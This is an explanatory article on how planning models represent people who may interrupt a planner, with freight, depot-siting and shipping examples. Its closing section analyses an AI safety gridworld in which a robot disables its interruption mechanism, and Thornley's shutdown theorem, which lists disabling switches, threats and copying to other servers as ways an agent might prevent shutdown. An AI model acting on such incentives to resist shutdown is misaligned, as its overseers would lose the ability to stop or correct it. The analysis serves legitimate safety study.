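# Modelling human interruption in planning: random disturbance or response to the plan

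## How a planner's model can represent people who may stop its work

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence and operations research that deals with choosing a course of action by predicting its results. A *planner* is a system that uses a model of the world to make these predictions, then picks the course of action that scores best on its objective. Most planners work among people who can stop them. An *interruption* is a human decision that stops, delays or cancels the planner's work.

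Some models of planning leave interruptions out. Others treat them as random events with a fixed probability, as events whose probability depends on what the planner does, or as the choices of a person who has her own aims and reasons about the planner. The choice matters because a planner has a reason to take a precaution only if the model contains some gain from taking it. The planner might reduce the loss from a stop, avoid situations where a stop is likely, or try to influence whether anyone decides to stop it. Testing whether only a model of people who respond to the planner can supply such reasons requires exact definitions.

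A freight planner might book ships, lorries and port slots for a furniture importer. In the coming month, a customer may cancel a large order, the dockworkers at one of the ports may strike, and the permit for an oversized load may come late, each of which depends on somebody's decision.

### States, actions and policies

The usual formal frame is the Markov decision process, or MDP. A *state* describes the world at one moment, including where each container is, which berths are open, and how far the pay talks have got. An *action* is something the planner can do in that state, such as booking a slot at Port A. The *transition model*, P(next state | state, action), gives the probability of each next state for each state and action. The *objective* scores what happens, typically by adding up a reward at each step. For the importer, that reward could be sales less freight charges and late fees.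 A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, and a plan is the course of action it produces. Solving an MDP means finding a policy with the highest expected total score.

A model is Markov if its present state includes everything from the past that is relevant to predicting the future. If failed talks last week make a strike more likely next week, the state has to include the failed talks. The survey *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) notes that this is a property of the model, not of the world, since a modeller can enlarge the state to include any finite stretch of history.

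The same survey points out that P(next state | state, action) is a family of distributions, one for each action the planner might take. Despite the bar, it is not an ordinary conditional probability, because the planner chooses the actions and the model assigns them no probability. Each distribution describes what would happen if the planner took that action, which can differ from what usually accompanied the action in past records.

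*A Tutorial Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2023) contrasts the MDP with the simpler Markov reward process, in which the state evolves by itself according to one fixed table of probabilities. An MDP has one table for each action, but fixing a policy combines them into a single table, which gives a Markov reward process. A freight company that has followed one policy for ten years has therefore, in effect, been observing a Markov reward process.

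### Five versions of one strike

The simplest way to treat a possible strike at the port in a given week is to leave it out of the model. The port is then open in every state, so a strike has probability zero even if newspapers report that one is likely. Planning languages long made this the natural choice. The standard notation for planning problems is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. *Real-World Planning with PDDL+ and Beyond* (2024) describes the biggest advance of the PDDL+ extension as its new constructs for sudden events and continuous processes that the planner does not cause.

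A planner's model can account for strikes without listing them as separate events. If a container booked through the port arrives on time in 92 per cent of cases, strikes may account for part of the other 8. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* calls this an implicit-event model, because the modeller has included the event's effects in the probabilities of the action's outcomes. An explicit-event model lists the strike separately, with its own effects, its probability of occurring in each state, and a rule for combining it with the planner's action at the time. This rule can be hard to specify. In the survey's example of an office robot, mail may arrive in the same minute that the robot empties the mailbox, and the outcome depends on which happens first.

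An *exogenous disturbance* is an event whose probabilities, in the planner's model, are the same whatever the planner does. For example, the model might give an interruption an unconditional probability P(I) of 0.03 a week, whether an importer books one container or a thousand. *Solving Relational MDPs with Exogenous Events and Additive Rewards* (2013) models people, in this case shop customers, this way. At each step, a customer arrives at a given shop with probability 0.4, regardless of stocking decisions, and empties the shop if it has stock.

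If the probability of a strike varies with the planner's situation or conduct, the strike is an *action-dependent chance*, P(I | state, action). The probability might be 0.03 in an ordinary week and 0.08 in a week when the importer books night shifts, but the strike is still modelled as random. The term "exogenous" is sometimes used more broadly, to include such events. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* defines exogenous events as those "beyond the control of the decision maker", counts other agents' actions among them, and includes a user's request for coffee in its robot example. But it also lets an event's probability vary with the state. In the same example, mail arrives with probability 0.2 when none is waiting and 0 when some is. By picking up waiting mail, the robot raises the chance of a new arrival from 0 to 0.2, so on the stricter definition that arrival is an action-dependent chance.

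The probability of an interruption can also depend on the planner's whole policy, written P(I | policy). Suppose the importer's contract with its carrier, which the union has read, sends all freight to another port on the first day of any strike. The clause may make the union less inclined to strike, or it may anger the union. Either way, it has an effect even in weeks when the carrier diverts no freight. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022) formalise this kind of dependence in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*. They write the decision process as M(π) = (S, A, P_π, r_π, ρ), where the states S, the actions A and the starting distribution ρ stay fixed, while the transition probabilities and rewards are functions of the deployed policy π. One of their motivating cases is a self-driving car whose presence on the road changes how pedestrians and other drivers behave.

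Mandal and colleagues write the value of a policy with two indices, one for the policy that acts and one for the policy to which the environment has adjusted. A planner that varies only the first treats the environment as fixed, even if the environment had adjusted to some earlier policy. The search takes the environment's response into account only when both indices vary together. A one-state example in their paper shows that the two searches can end at different policies. Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2024), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments*, also let the environment depend on its own previous dynamics, which suits a union whose members take months to change their minds.

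Dependence on a policy is easy to mistake for dependence on an action. Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory, shows the difference. In the version used in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), a player takes either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one that holds $1. The opaque box holds $10 if a predictor expected the player to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The player's policy is a probability p of taking the opaque box alone. The predictor reads this policy and, with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α), forecasts that the player will take the opaque box alone, where α is the predictor's accuracy. If α is 0.9, the probability of that forecast is 0.9 for a player who always takes the opaque box alone and 0.5 for a player who decides by tossing a fair coin (p = 0.5). The forecast depends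 on the player's policy, so how the coin lands doesn't affect it. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) states the general form as π_j = F_j(π_0), where F_j turns the agent's policy π_0 into the policy of a "dependant", which may be another agent or part of the environment.

However, interruptions that seem to depend on the planner's policy often depend only on its past actions. If the union knows the importer only from the bookings it has seen, then a state that records those bookings contains all the information the union has about the importer, and P(I | state, action) is sufficient. Interruptions can depend on the policy itself only if people learn about it some other way, such as from a published contract or a leaked contingency plan, or by working out what the planner would do.

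That person is the last version. Here the union has aims, which a utility function u can stand for, and beliefs b about the world and the planner. It strikes when it expects to do better by striking:

P(I) = P( E_b[u(strike)] > E_b[u(work)] )

The outer probability reflects the planner's uncertainty about what the union wants and believes. A well-developed formal model of this kind is the interactive POMDP, which Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi introduced in 2005. (A POMDP is an MDP whose state the planner can only partly observe.) Its states pair the physical situation with a model of the other agent. In *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014), a full "intentional" model of the other agent includes its beliefs, its possible actions and observations, how it thinks the world works, its rewards and its standard for a good choice. Subintentional models are simpler,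 and in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (2011) only intentional models include beliefs, preferences and rationality. The 2011 paper also assumes that no action directly changes another agent's model, so the importer can change what the union believes only by doing something that the union then observes.

To predict what the union will do, the planner must now solve the union's decision problem, which contains a model of the planner, which contains a model of the union, and so on. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) describes the usual way to stop this recursion, which is to end it at a fixed depth with ordinary POMDPs that treat other agents as noise in the transitions. A strategic model built this way therefore still treats other agents' behaviour as random at its lowest level.

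A model of what the union wants can predict its response to policies nobody has tried, which a fitted response function, P(I | policy), may be unable to do. Mandal and colleagues deliberately do without a rational responder. They contrast their framework with Stackelberg games, in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower chooses the reply that maximises its own utility. A fitted function is a fair guide to policies like those already tried. But if the importer considers offering the dockers a share of its savings, which nobody has tried, there may be no relevant data behind the function's estimate. A model of what the dockers want still yields a prediction, though it is only as good as the guess about what they want.

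### Decision processes with exogenous inputs

The exogenous disturbance has the sharpest formal treatment of the five, and researchers in operations research and reinforcement learning have built a good deal on it. Sinclair, Frujeri and colleagues (2023), in *Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs*, define an Exo-MDP by splitting the state in two. One part, x, is the system that the planner's actions affect. The other is a sequence of exogenous inputs ξ₁, ξ₂, and so on. At time t the planner picks an action a_t knowing x_t and the inputs so far. Then the next input comes from a distribution that may depend on earlier inputs but not on the action:

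P(ξ_t | earlier inputs, x_t, a_t) = P(ξ_t | earlier inputs)

Given the action a_t and the input ξ_t, known functions determine the next system state, x_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, ξ_t), and the planner's reward, r(s_t, a_t, ξ_t), where s_t is the current system state together with the past inputs. The distribution of the inputs is the only thing the planner doesn't know. *Exploiting Exogenous Structure for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Wan, Sinclair and colleagues, 2024) mostly treats the inputs as independent draws from one distribution, while *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) lets each input depend on the one before. A strike this week may therefore make a strike next week more likely and still count as exogenous.

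Wan and colleagues' standard example is a stockroom. Next period's inventory is (inventory + order − demand)⁺, where the raised plus sign turns negative results into zero. With 30 sofas in stock and 20 on order, a demand for 45 leaves 5, and a demand for 60 leaves none and ten buyers without a sofa. The order affects how many sofas are left but, by assumption, not how many people want one.

If strikes are exogenous, an analyst can keep last year's strike dates fixed and rerun the year under any booking policy. If different bookings should have changed the dates, the strikes were not exogenous. Sinclair and colleagues and Liang and colleagues both rely on such replays. Sinclair and colleagues call the independence a first-order approximation, in that placing one customer's virtual machine on a particular server rack does not directly affect future requests to a cloud service.

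An exogenous variable can still affect which choice is best. Sinclair and colleagues give the example of a sailor who must pick a route before knowing the wind, which the choice of route does not affect. The wind blows east with probability 0.49 and west with probability 0.51. The first route takes 100 units of time in an east wind and 50 in a west wind; the second takes 1 and 51. The averages are 74.5 and 26.5, so the sailor should take the second route. Earlier, Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, had looked for conditions under which a learner can separate out the exogenous part and focus on the rest. Sinclair and colleagues object that in resource management this produces poor policies that ignore demand.

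One problem with the definition is that any MDP with finitely many states, actions and reward values can be rewritten as an Exo-MDP, as Wan and colleagues prove. Their method makes all the random draws in advance. The exogenous input lists a next state for every pairing of a state with an action, and the planner's action only selects which entry to read. The input becomes enormous (three states and two actions already allow 3⁶ = 729 lists of next states, before counting rewards), but the proof still holds. Sinclair and colleagues do something similar with a single random number between 0 and 1.

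In the importer example, the model draws a number between 0 and 1 each Monday, and a strike follows if the number is below 0.03 in an ordinary week or below 0.08 in a week with night shifts. The planner cannot influence the number, but its decision to schedule night shifts has a large effect on the chance of a strike. The strike is therefore action-dependent, even though all the randomness behind it is exogenous. For this reason, it is more useful to ask whether a particular event is exogenous than whether the whole model is.

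### Two kinds of endogenous uncertainty

Operations research reached the same subject through stochastic programming, which optimises decisions over a set of weighted scenarios, with some decisions made before the uncertain values are known and others after. Cremaschi and Siirola, in *Solution Approaches to Stochastic Programming Problems under Endogenous and/or Exogenous Uncertainties*, call a parameter exogenous if its value is revealed at a known stage regardless of the decisions. Their example is demand, which planners usually treat as independent of how much capacity a plant adds. They divide endogenous uncertainty into two types. In Type I, the decisions affect the value itself or its probability. For example, spending money to protect a facility makes it less likely to fail after a disaster. In Type II, the decisions affect only when the value is revealed. A drug company learns whether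 a trial has succeeded when the trial ends, so starting earlier reveals the result sooner but does not make success more likely.

Usage varies here too. Vayanos, Kuhn and Rustem, in *Decision rules for information discovery in multi-stage stochastic programming*, use "endogenous" only for cases where decisions affect when an uncertain quantity is observed, and credit the terms to Jonsbråten. In their formulation, a vector z of zeros and ones records which uncertain quantities the planner has paid to observe. Later decisions y must satisfy y(ξ) = y(z∘ξ), so they may depend on a component of ξ only if its entry in z is 1. For example, an oil company that has not built a platform at a site cannot make its pipeline plans depend on how much oil is there.

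The late permit shows both types. If the road authority judges oversized loads by a fixed table of weights and bridges, applying in March instead of May gets the importer the same answer two months sooner, which is Type II. Splitting the load, or routing it away from the weak bridge, changes the answer, which is Type I. In MDP terms, Type I is the action-dependent chance of interruption, P(I | state, action). Type II has no counterpart among the five versions of the strike because it concerns the information the planner has at its next choice, and it can occur whether the strike has fixed odds or the union acts strategically. Real enquiries don't always fit just one type. Asking the dockers in March whether they mean to walk out in May is Type II if they have already decided, but may be Type I if they hadn't thought of it.

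### Cases near the boundary

Suppose dockers strike in 2 per cent of weeks at Port A and in 10 per cent at Port B, all over a pension dispute, and nobody at either port has heard of the importer. A strike at B is exogenous, because its probability is 0.10 whatever the planner books. A strike that holds up the importer's container is an action-dependent chance, because its probability is 0.02 if the planner books A and 0.10 if it books B. The planner can cut its exposure by a factor of five by booking A instead of B, while every docker decides exactly as before. A *reactive model* is one in which a person's decision depends on the planner's action, plan or policy. Nothing in this example is reactive, but the formula P(I | state, action) would look the same if it were, because it doesn't show why the probabilities differ.

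If a manager has scheduled a terminal to shut down at 5 p.m., it closes then whatever the planner does. The closing is thus an exogenous disturbance with probability 1. PDDL can represent it with timed initial literals, which are facts that become true or false at times known in advance, independently of the planner's actions. IPC-4, the 2004 round of the International Planning Competition, used them. Whether a ship is only half loaded at closing time depends on when loading began. Over a longer horizon, a planner that can write to the manager might have reason to model the closing time as something that could change.

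An inspector who follows a published rule is harder to classify. Under the Paris MoU, an agreement among maritime authorities on inspecting foreign ships in port, a ship's risk category sets how often inspectors must board. The Danish Maritime Authority's *Inspection intervals* gives the intervals as every third year for low-risk ships, every year for standard ones and every six months for high-risk ones, with the inspection at the first port call after the period ends. According to the shipping association BIMCO (2018), a ship with five or more points on the risk calculator counts as high-risk, and the points come partly from its history. The human decision therefore depends on the planner's situation, since a ship with a better record gets fewer visits. But the inspector need not have any view about the planner, and a small table is enough to predict the visit. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods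 for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* includes finite state controllers, simple machines that move from one state to the next by rule, among its subintentional models, and an inspector bound by the calendar would fit that description well enough.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a useful test. Roughly, an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. If a heater were rewired to cool the room, its thermostat would carry on as before, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat together with the process that created it passes the test. Likewise, if inspections stopped making ships safer, an inspector bound by the six-month rule would still come every six months, but the authorities behind the rule would presumably rewrite it. The Danish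 page also allows the authority to inspect earlier than the interval requires. To that extent, a table cannot fully represent the inspections, because they depend on somebody's judgement.

These cases differ in whether a person or nature causes the event, and in whether its probability depends on the planner. All four combinations occur, though people tend to treat the two distinctions as one.

| | Odds independent of the planner | Odds dependent on the planner |
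|---|---|---|
| Human decision | A dock strike over national pensions | A customer cancels after a second late delivery |
| Natural event | A storm at sea | A slope gives way after the haulier's lorries have loosened it |

A model can therefore represent a person as pure chance and a hillside as something that depends on what the planner does. The calculation that ranks policies uses the probabilities and rewards, not the names of events. Changing the word "strike" to "storm" throughout a transition model, with the same numbers, leaves every policy's score unchanged.

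## Hedging, avoidance and prevention: a worked example

Since a planner ranks policies by probabilities and rewards alone, one small job with definite numbers can show which precautions it has a reason to take. Suppose the importer's planner must bring in a single container. The job is worth 100 if it finishes and 20 if a dock strike interrupts it, because late furniture still sells, at a discount and after penalties. In the planner's model the chance of a strike is 20 per cent whatever the planner does. With no precaution, the job is worth

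0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 = 84

The risk therefore lowers the planner's expected value by 16. The planner might respond with hedging, avoidance or prevention, which are collectively called *guarding*.

*Hedging* reduces the loss from an interruption without changing its probability. The importer might keep spare sofas in an inland warehouse, so that customers still get deliveries while the container sits in the port. *Avoidance* arranges the work so that there are fewer occasions for interruption, without changing anyone's decision, for example by using a port with fewer strikes. *Prevention* acts on the decision to interrupt. The planner might persuade the dockers not to strike, or keep their strike from taking effect by bringing in another crew to unload the ship. Economists call reducing the size of a loss self-insurance and reducing its probability self-protection, so self-protection covers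 both avoidance and prevention.

### Pricing the precautions

Suppose the spare stock costs 6 and raises the value of an interrupted job from 20 to 70. The plan is then worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 70 − 6 = 88, which is 4 more than doing nothing.

Spending the same 6 on talks with the union gives 84 − 6 = 78. The model fixes the chance of a strike at 20 per cent under every action, so the planner scores the talks as an expense of 6 with no benefit, although real dockers might well have settled after them.

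Another option is a quieter port up the coast, which also costs 6 more and has a 5 per cent chance of a strike. Using this port is worth 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 20 − 6 = 90, the best result so far. As in the earlier choice between Port A and Port B, no docker's decision changes.

| Plan | Chance of interruption | Value if interrupted | Cost | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No precaution | 20% | 20 | 0 | 84 |
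| Spare stock | 20% | 70 | 6 | 88 |
| Talks with the union | 20% | 20 | 6 | 78 |
| Quieter port | 5% | 20 | 6 | 90 |
| Quieter port and spare stock | 5% | 70 | 12 | 86.5 |

Buying both useful precautions is worse than buying either one alone.

### When lowering the chance pays

Write V for the value of the finished job, W for its value if interrupted, and p for the chance of interruption. The expected value is (1 − p)V + pW, which rearranges to V − p(V − W). The difference V − W is the stake, the amount the planner loses if someone stops it. Paying c to lower the chance from p to p′ changes the expected value to V − p′(V − W) − c. This is an improvement exactly when

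(p − p′) × (V − W) > c

The quieter port passes the test because 0.15 × 80 = 12, which exceeds its cost of 6. The talks fail because 0 × 80 = 0. A hedge needs a different test because it raises W without changing p. It is worthwhile when p times the rise in W exceeds its cost. Here, that product is 0.2 × 50 = 10.

Once the importer has the spare stock, though, an interruption loses it only 100 − 70 = 30 instead of 80, so the same fall in probability is worth 0.15 × 30 = 4.5, which doesn't cover the 6. The spare stock is also worth less at the quieter port. It protects against something that happens only 5 per cent of the time there, so its worth drops from 10 to 2.5. The planner would still buy both if each cost 2. But the better the hedge, the less the planner gains from making an interruption rarer, and it gains nothing if the hedge removes the whole loss.

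These calculations depend on the planner's estimate of p, which may be wrong. Suppose the spare stock is the only precaution available. A planner who puts the chance at 5 per cent when it is really 20 per cent skips the stock and loses 4. One who makes the opposite mistake buys it needlessly and loses 3.5. *Facility Location Decisions with Random Disruptions and Imperfect Estimation* also reports that underestimating the probability of disruption raises expected cost more than overestimating it, in a simplified model where a firm can pay to protect its sites. In the freight job the difference is small, and overestimating would be the more expensive mistake if the stock cost 7.

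### Exposure and the reason to hurry

So far the 20 per cent has applied to the whole job, however long it takes, but many risks accumulate by the day. Suppose each day brings a 2 per cent chance of a strike, independent of the other days and of anything the planner does. A job of n days finishes only if no strike occurs in that time, which has probability 0.98ⁿ. A strike therefore interrupts a ten-day job 18.3 per cent of the time and a five-day job 9.6 per cent of the time.

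With a stake of 80, that difference is worth about 6.9. The planner should pay 6 for express handling that halves the time in port, unless it has bought the spare stock. Having the spare stock would cut the value of hurrying to about 2.6.

The planner's model treats a strike as a random daily event and contains no dockers who notice or respond to the plan. Hurrying doesn't change the chance of a strike on day seven, but it can get the container off the quay before then. By the definitions above this is avoidance, and a planner has a reason to do it even when strikes are purely random. An observer might mistake it for a race to get clear before the dockers could stop it.

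The value of hurrying depends on when the risk falls. If the whole 18.3 per cent falls on day eight, when the union counts a strike ballot, the five-day job escapes it and hurrying is worth 14.6. If it all falls on day three, hurrying is worth nothing. Hurrying also doesn't help if a customs officer holds 18.3 per cent of containers regardless of how long they stay. Entering the risk as a percentage per day therefore gives a reason to hurry that a percentage per job does not, although both treat the interruption as chance.

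Splitting the job also reduces the expected loss. Suppose half the furniture can leave after day five and the rest after day ten, each half carries half the stake, and a strike cannot affect furniture that has already left. The expected loss then falls by about 3.5, from 14.6 to 40 × 0.096 + 40 × 0.183, or about 11.2.

### Depots that may close, with fixed odds

Firms face a larger version of this problem when they choose where to put depots. The classical calculation weighs the fixed cost of each depot against the cost of transport to customers and assumes that every depot always works. Snyder and Daskin drop that assumption in *Models for Reliable Supply Chain Network Design* (2014). They introduced the approach in *Reliability Models for Facility Location* (2005), which lists "labor actions" alongside bad weather and changes of ownership as reasons depots fail.

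In the example, depots serve the capitals of the 48 contiguous American states and Washington, DC, with demand in proportion to state populations. Transport costs $470,228 a year in the cheapest ordinary plan. If a strike or a long power cut closes the depot in Sacramento, customers on the west coast must be supplied from Iowa and Texas, and the transport bill rises by 117 per cent, although Sacramento handles only 19 per cent of demand. The depot in Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, handles 29 per cent, but losing it raises the bill by only 52 per cent because other depots are closer to its customers than to Sacramento's.

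A more reliable plan opens eight depots. It costs 7 per cent more by the classical measure, but the worst single closure would raise its transport bill to $476,374, which is about the same as the ordinary plan's bill in a year with no closures.

In the general model, each scenario s is a set of closed depots, with a probability q_s that does not depend on which depots the planner chooses. The planner minimises the fixed costs plus the sum over scenarios of q_s times the transport cost in that scenario. A simpler version gives every depot that can fail the same probability q. A customer then gets goods from the nearest depot with probability 1 − q, from the second nearest with probability q(1 − q), and so on outwards. Replacing one of these depots with another does not make a closure less likely, so the planner hedges by having good backups.

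*Reliable Facility Location Design under the Risk of Disruptions* (Cui, Ouyang and Shen, 2010) lets the chance of disruption vary by site. In a slightly different version of the same example, depots in the Gulf coast states have a 10 per cent chance of disruption from hurricanes, and all other sites have a 0.1 per cent chance. The ordinary plan has five depots, including one in Montgomery, Alabama, and one in Austin, Texas. The recommended plan also has five, but moves those two to Atlanta and Oklahoma City. It includes no backup for Sacramento, where a closure would be very expensive but is now very unlikely.

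| Plan | Normal yearly cost | Expected failure cost |
|---|---|---|
| Five depots, two in Gulf states | $857,128 | $130,344 |
| Eight depots, two in Gulf states | $919,298 | $97,706 |
| Five depots, none in Gulf states | $888,009 | $3,989 |

The transport bill would be $679,022 if Atlanta closed and $639,631 if Montgomery closed. The move to Atlanta therefore makes a closure more expensive but much rarer. This is avoidance, whereas a hedge would make a closure less expensive. The probability of a closure at each site stays fixed throughout.

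However, the comparison overstates the gain. Cui and colleagues multiply the probability of each closure by the whole transport bill that follows, when they should multiply it by only the increase in the bill. If we count only the increase and ignore simultaneous closures, the ordinary plan loses about $27,000 a year to disruption, while leaving the Gulf states adds about $31,000 to normal costs. At a 10 per cent risk, the move costs slightly more than it saves, but it would pay off at a somewhat higher risk. The error affects only their introductory illustration, because the full model weights normal and backup deliveries correctly.

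Another of their examples shows that a hedge can itself fail. A customer's main depot is 10 units away and fails 10 per cent of the time. One backup is also 10 units away and fails 20 per cent of the time, while another is 20 units away and fails 10 per cent of the time. Leaving the customer unserved carries a penalty of 1,000. The expected cost is 9 + 0.8 + 20 = 29.8 with the nearer backup and 9 + 1.8 + 10 = 20.8 with the farther one. The paper prints 11.98 for the farther backup, which fits a depot that fails only 1 per cent of the time. With either figure, the farther, more reliable backup is the better choice.

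### Plans that change the odds

Pantuso writes in *Solution of Stochastic Facility Location Problems with Combinatorially many Decision-Dependent Distributions* that research on siting depots and shops treats uncertainty "almost exclusively" as exogenous. In his model, the set of open sites determines the probabilities, though he applies it to customer demand rather than to closures.

*Production planning under demand and endogenous supply uncertainty* (Hewitt and Pantuso, 2025) applies the idea to suppliers. A company divides its orders among factories, each of which delivers an uncertain share of usable goods. Choosing a better-run factory, like choosing the quieter port, changes the company's odds without changing the factories. But the size of the order can change how a factory performs. Its workers may improve with practice, or a large order may wear out the machines and tire the staff.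 Hewitt and Pantuso report that modelling uncertain supply and uncertain demand together raises expected profit much more than modelling only one of them.

For shipping routes, Sharma and Lau (2026), in *Securing the Flow*, solve the same planning problem with fixed and with decision-dependent probabilities. Their stylised case, based loosely on India, has a national planner importing crude oil, two kinds of gas and fertiliser past straits that may close. Before knowing which of nine scenarios will occur, the planner commits to some of 28 transport links and decides how much stock to hold. It routes the cargo afterwards. The probability of scenario s is

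p_s(y) = p̄_s + Σₐ δ_sa yₐ

where p̄_s is the baseline probability, yₐ is 1 if the planner has committed to link a and 0 otherwise, and δ_sa is the amount by which that commitment shifts the probability. The authors chose these shifts themselves, none larger than half a percentage point.

A planner that prepares only for average conditions commits to 13 links. Given all nine scenarios at fixed odds, it commits to 18, and the cost falls by about 1.3 per cent. If its commitments also shift the odds, it commits to 21 links, which costs 0.67 per cent less than the 18-link plan would under the same shifting odds. If the shifts are five times as large, it commits to 20 links and the saving rises to 4.6 per cent.

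The planner holds 4,250 units of stock whether the odds are fixed or shifting, but the existing storage has room for only 100 more, so the stock could hardly have grown. When Sharma and Lau let a planner that already took the shifting odds into account build more storage, at an assumed medium price, it added 1,775 units of capacity and its number of links fell from 21 to 20. More hedging reduced the need for other precautions, as in the freight job, although one link is a small change and the building costs are guesses.

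That planner scores a plan half on expected cost and half on the average cost in the worst 20 per cent of cases. By the same standard, the quieter port in the freight example scores 82 and the spare stock 76. With the worst 5 per cent instead, the port drops to 52, because those are exactly the cases in which a strike catches the unprotected container, and the stock stays at 76. A planner that gives enough weight to rare disasters may therefore choose a hedge over a lower chance of interruption. In the shipping case, however, the plan had 21 links whether the planner used the worst half of cases or the worst 1 per cent.

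In Sharma and Lau's equations, the planner's commitments change the probability that a strait closes, although they describe their shifts as adjustments for exposure and deny that signing a contract causes or prevents a closure. Two of the nine scenarios are closures of the Strait of Hormuz, and the commitments in the base plan lower their combined probability from 17 to 16.72 per cent. The lower probability applies to every cargo, including any that would still go through the strait. By contrast, moving the container to a quieter port left the dockers at the old port just as likely to strike. An optimiser using these equations therefore has an incentive to sign contracts in order to make a closure itself less likely.

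## Does only a model of responding people give a reason to prevent interruption?

Sharma and Lau's shipping equations reward a planner for making closures less likely, yet they contain no people, only probabilities that shift with the planner's commitments. That is awkward for a tempting argument about where a reason for prevention can come from:

1. A planner tries to change an event only if its model links its actions to that event.
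2. Noise has no link to the planner's actions.
3. Only a model of people who respond to the planner supplies such a link.
4. Therefore, only a model of responding people gives a planner a reason to prevent interruption.

The freight job seems to support the argument. With the chance of a strike fixed at 20 per cent, paying for talks with the union lowered the plan's score from 84 to 78. Talks seem worth paying for only if the model lets the dockers respond to them.

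The conclusion follows from the premises, and the premise that a link is needed holds up well. But one of the other premises fails, and which one depends on what "noise" means. If it means an exogenous disturbance, noise has no link to the planner's actions by definition, but noise and responding people are then not the only possibilities, because interruption could also be due to action-dependent chance. If "noise" includes action-dependent chance, some noise does have a link to the planner's actions. A small example from AI research shows the problem.

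### A robot with an off switch

A gridworld is a test environment laid out like a chessboard, in which an agent moves one cell at a time. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes several built at the AI company DeepMind to study safety problems. In one, a robot must cross a warehouse through a narrow corridor, where, according to the accompanying story, it often needs switching off so that it won't collide with other workers. The program simulates these interruptions without any workers, using a tile in the corridor that has a 50 per cent chance of freezing the robot for the rest of the run. A button, a little out of the way, disables the tile.

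Reaching the goal earns 50 points, each step costs 1, and a run lasts at most 100 steps. The direct route takes 8 steps, so it scores 42 if the robot doesn't freeze. The route by the button takes 12 steps and scores 38. Write W for the score of a run in which the robot freezes. The direct route is then worth

0.5 × 42 + 0.5 × W = 21 + W/2

while the button route is worth 38 for certain. Pressing the button therefore pays whenever W is below 34.

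In this environment W is about −100, because a frozen robot keeps losing a point per step until the run ends. The direct route is therefore worth −29, which is 67 points worse than pressing. Pressing would still be better if the detour added 70 steps instead of 4, or if the tile froze the robot only 3 per cent of the time.

The penalty for freezing is harsh, but a mild one would also give the planner a reason to prevent interruption. If a frozen run scored 0, the direct route would be worth 21, still well below the detour's 38. Leike and colleagues point out more generally that if shutdown gives a return of zero, an agent gains by preventing it when it expects a positive return from continuing, and by switching itself off when it expects a negative one. In the warehouse, the score for a frozen run, W, would have to fall in the narrow range between 34 and 42 for the planner neither to take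 the detour nor to prefer freezing to finishing.

Nobody in this model reacts to the robot. The tile freezes the robot half the time, no matter how often the robot has pressed the button, and nobody notices the robot heading for the button or moves the button out of reach.

Pressing the button can count as preventing human interruption even though the program contains no human decision. Only the story says that the tile stands for people who need the robot to stop, and relabelling it as an oily floor would leave the best policy unchanged. But if the tile does stand for a human decision, pressing the button stops that decision from taking effect, and the planner has a reason to press it without representing the human.

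Leike and colleagues did not want the robot to press the button. They judge it by a separate measure, hidden from the robot, that counts only runs without an interruption. In those runs the direct route scores 42 and the detour to the button scores 38. They admit that this measure fails if the robot knows in advance whether it will freeze. Learning algorithms differ in whether they end up pressing the button, but a planner that computes the best policy from the rules always will.

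### Thornley's shutdown button

The warehouse is one environment with numbers its designers picked. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) proves something more general in *The shutdown problem*. He considers an agent in what he calls a shutdown-influencing state, where it can try to prevent people from pressing its shutdown button, leave the button alone, or try to cause them to press it. The agent's probabilities that somebody presses the button are f, g and h respectively, with f < g < h. If somebody presses it, the agent shuts down at once, and otherwise it carries on. The agent's choice affects only the probabilities of these two outcomes, not what follows from either.

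The probabilities are the agent's own beliefs, which may be wrong. A robot that believes a broken button works has as much reason to press it as it would if the button worked.

Thornley's theorem rests on six conditions:

- The agent's preference between two prospects does not depend on what else is on offer.
- It looks at least one step ahead, predicts what it would choose or get after each action, and judges the actions by those predictions.
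- It has no objection to manipulating the button as such. If two histories differ only in whether it tried, it is indifferent between them.
- Shifting probability between prospects that it likes equally makes no difference to it.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- If it prefers X to Y, it prefers a higher chance of X and a lower chance of Y, and the reverse also holds.

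Under these conditions, an agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what follows without a press, and to cause a press if it prefers what follows with one. To sketch the proof, let P be what the agent expects after a press and U what it expects without one. Leaving the button alone gives P with probability g and U with probability 1 − g. Trying to prevent the press moves some of that probability from P to U, so an agent that prefers U will try to prevent it.

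A planner that maximises an expected score meets all six conditions, as long as its objective doesn't score the attempt itself. Suppose the importer's manager can cancel the freight job, which is worth 100 if it finishes and 20 if she cancels. The chance that she cancels is 5 per cent if the planner tries to prevent it (f), 20 per cent if the planner leaves her alone (g) and 60 per cent if it tries to cause it (h). The expected scores are then 96, 84 and 52, so the planner tries to prevent cancellation. If furniture prices collapse and finishing is worth only 10, the scores become 10.5, 12 and 16, and the planner tries to get the job cancelled.

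The manager appears in this model only as the 20 per cent chance. Thornley's examples of how an agent might prevent a shutdown include disabling the switch, making promises or threats, and copying itself to other servers. Threatening a person is very different from disabling a switch, but the theorem treats both simply as actions that lower the chance of a press from g to f.

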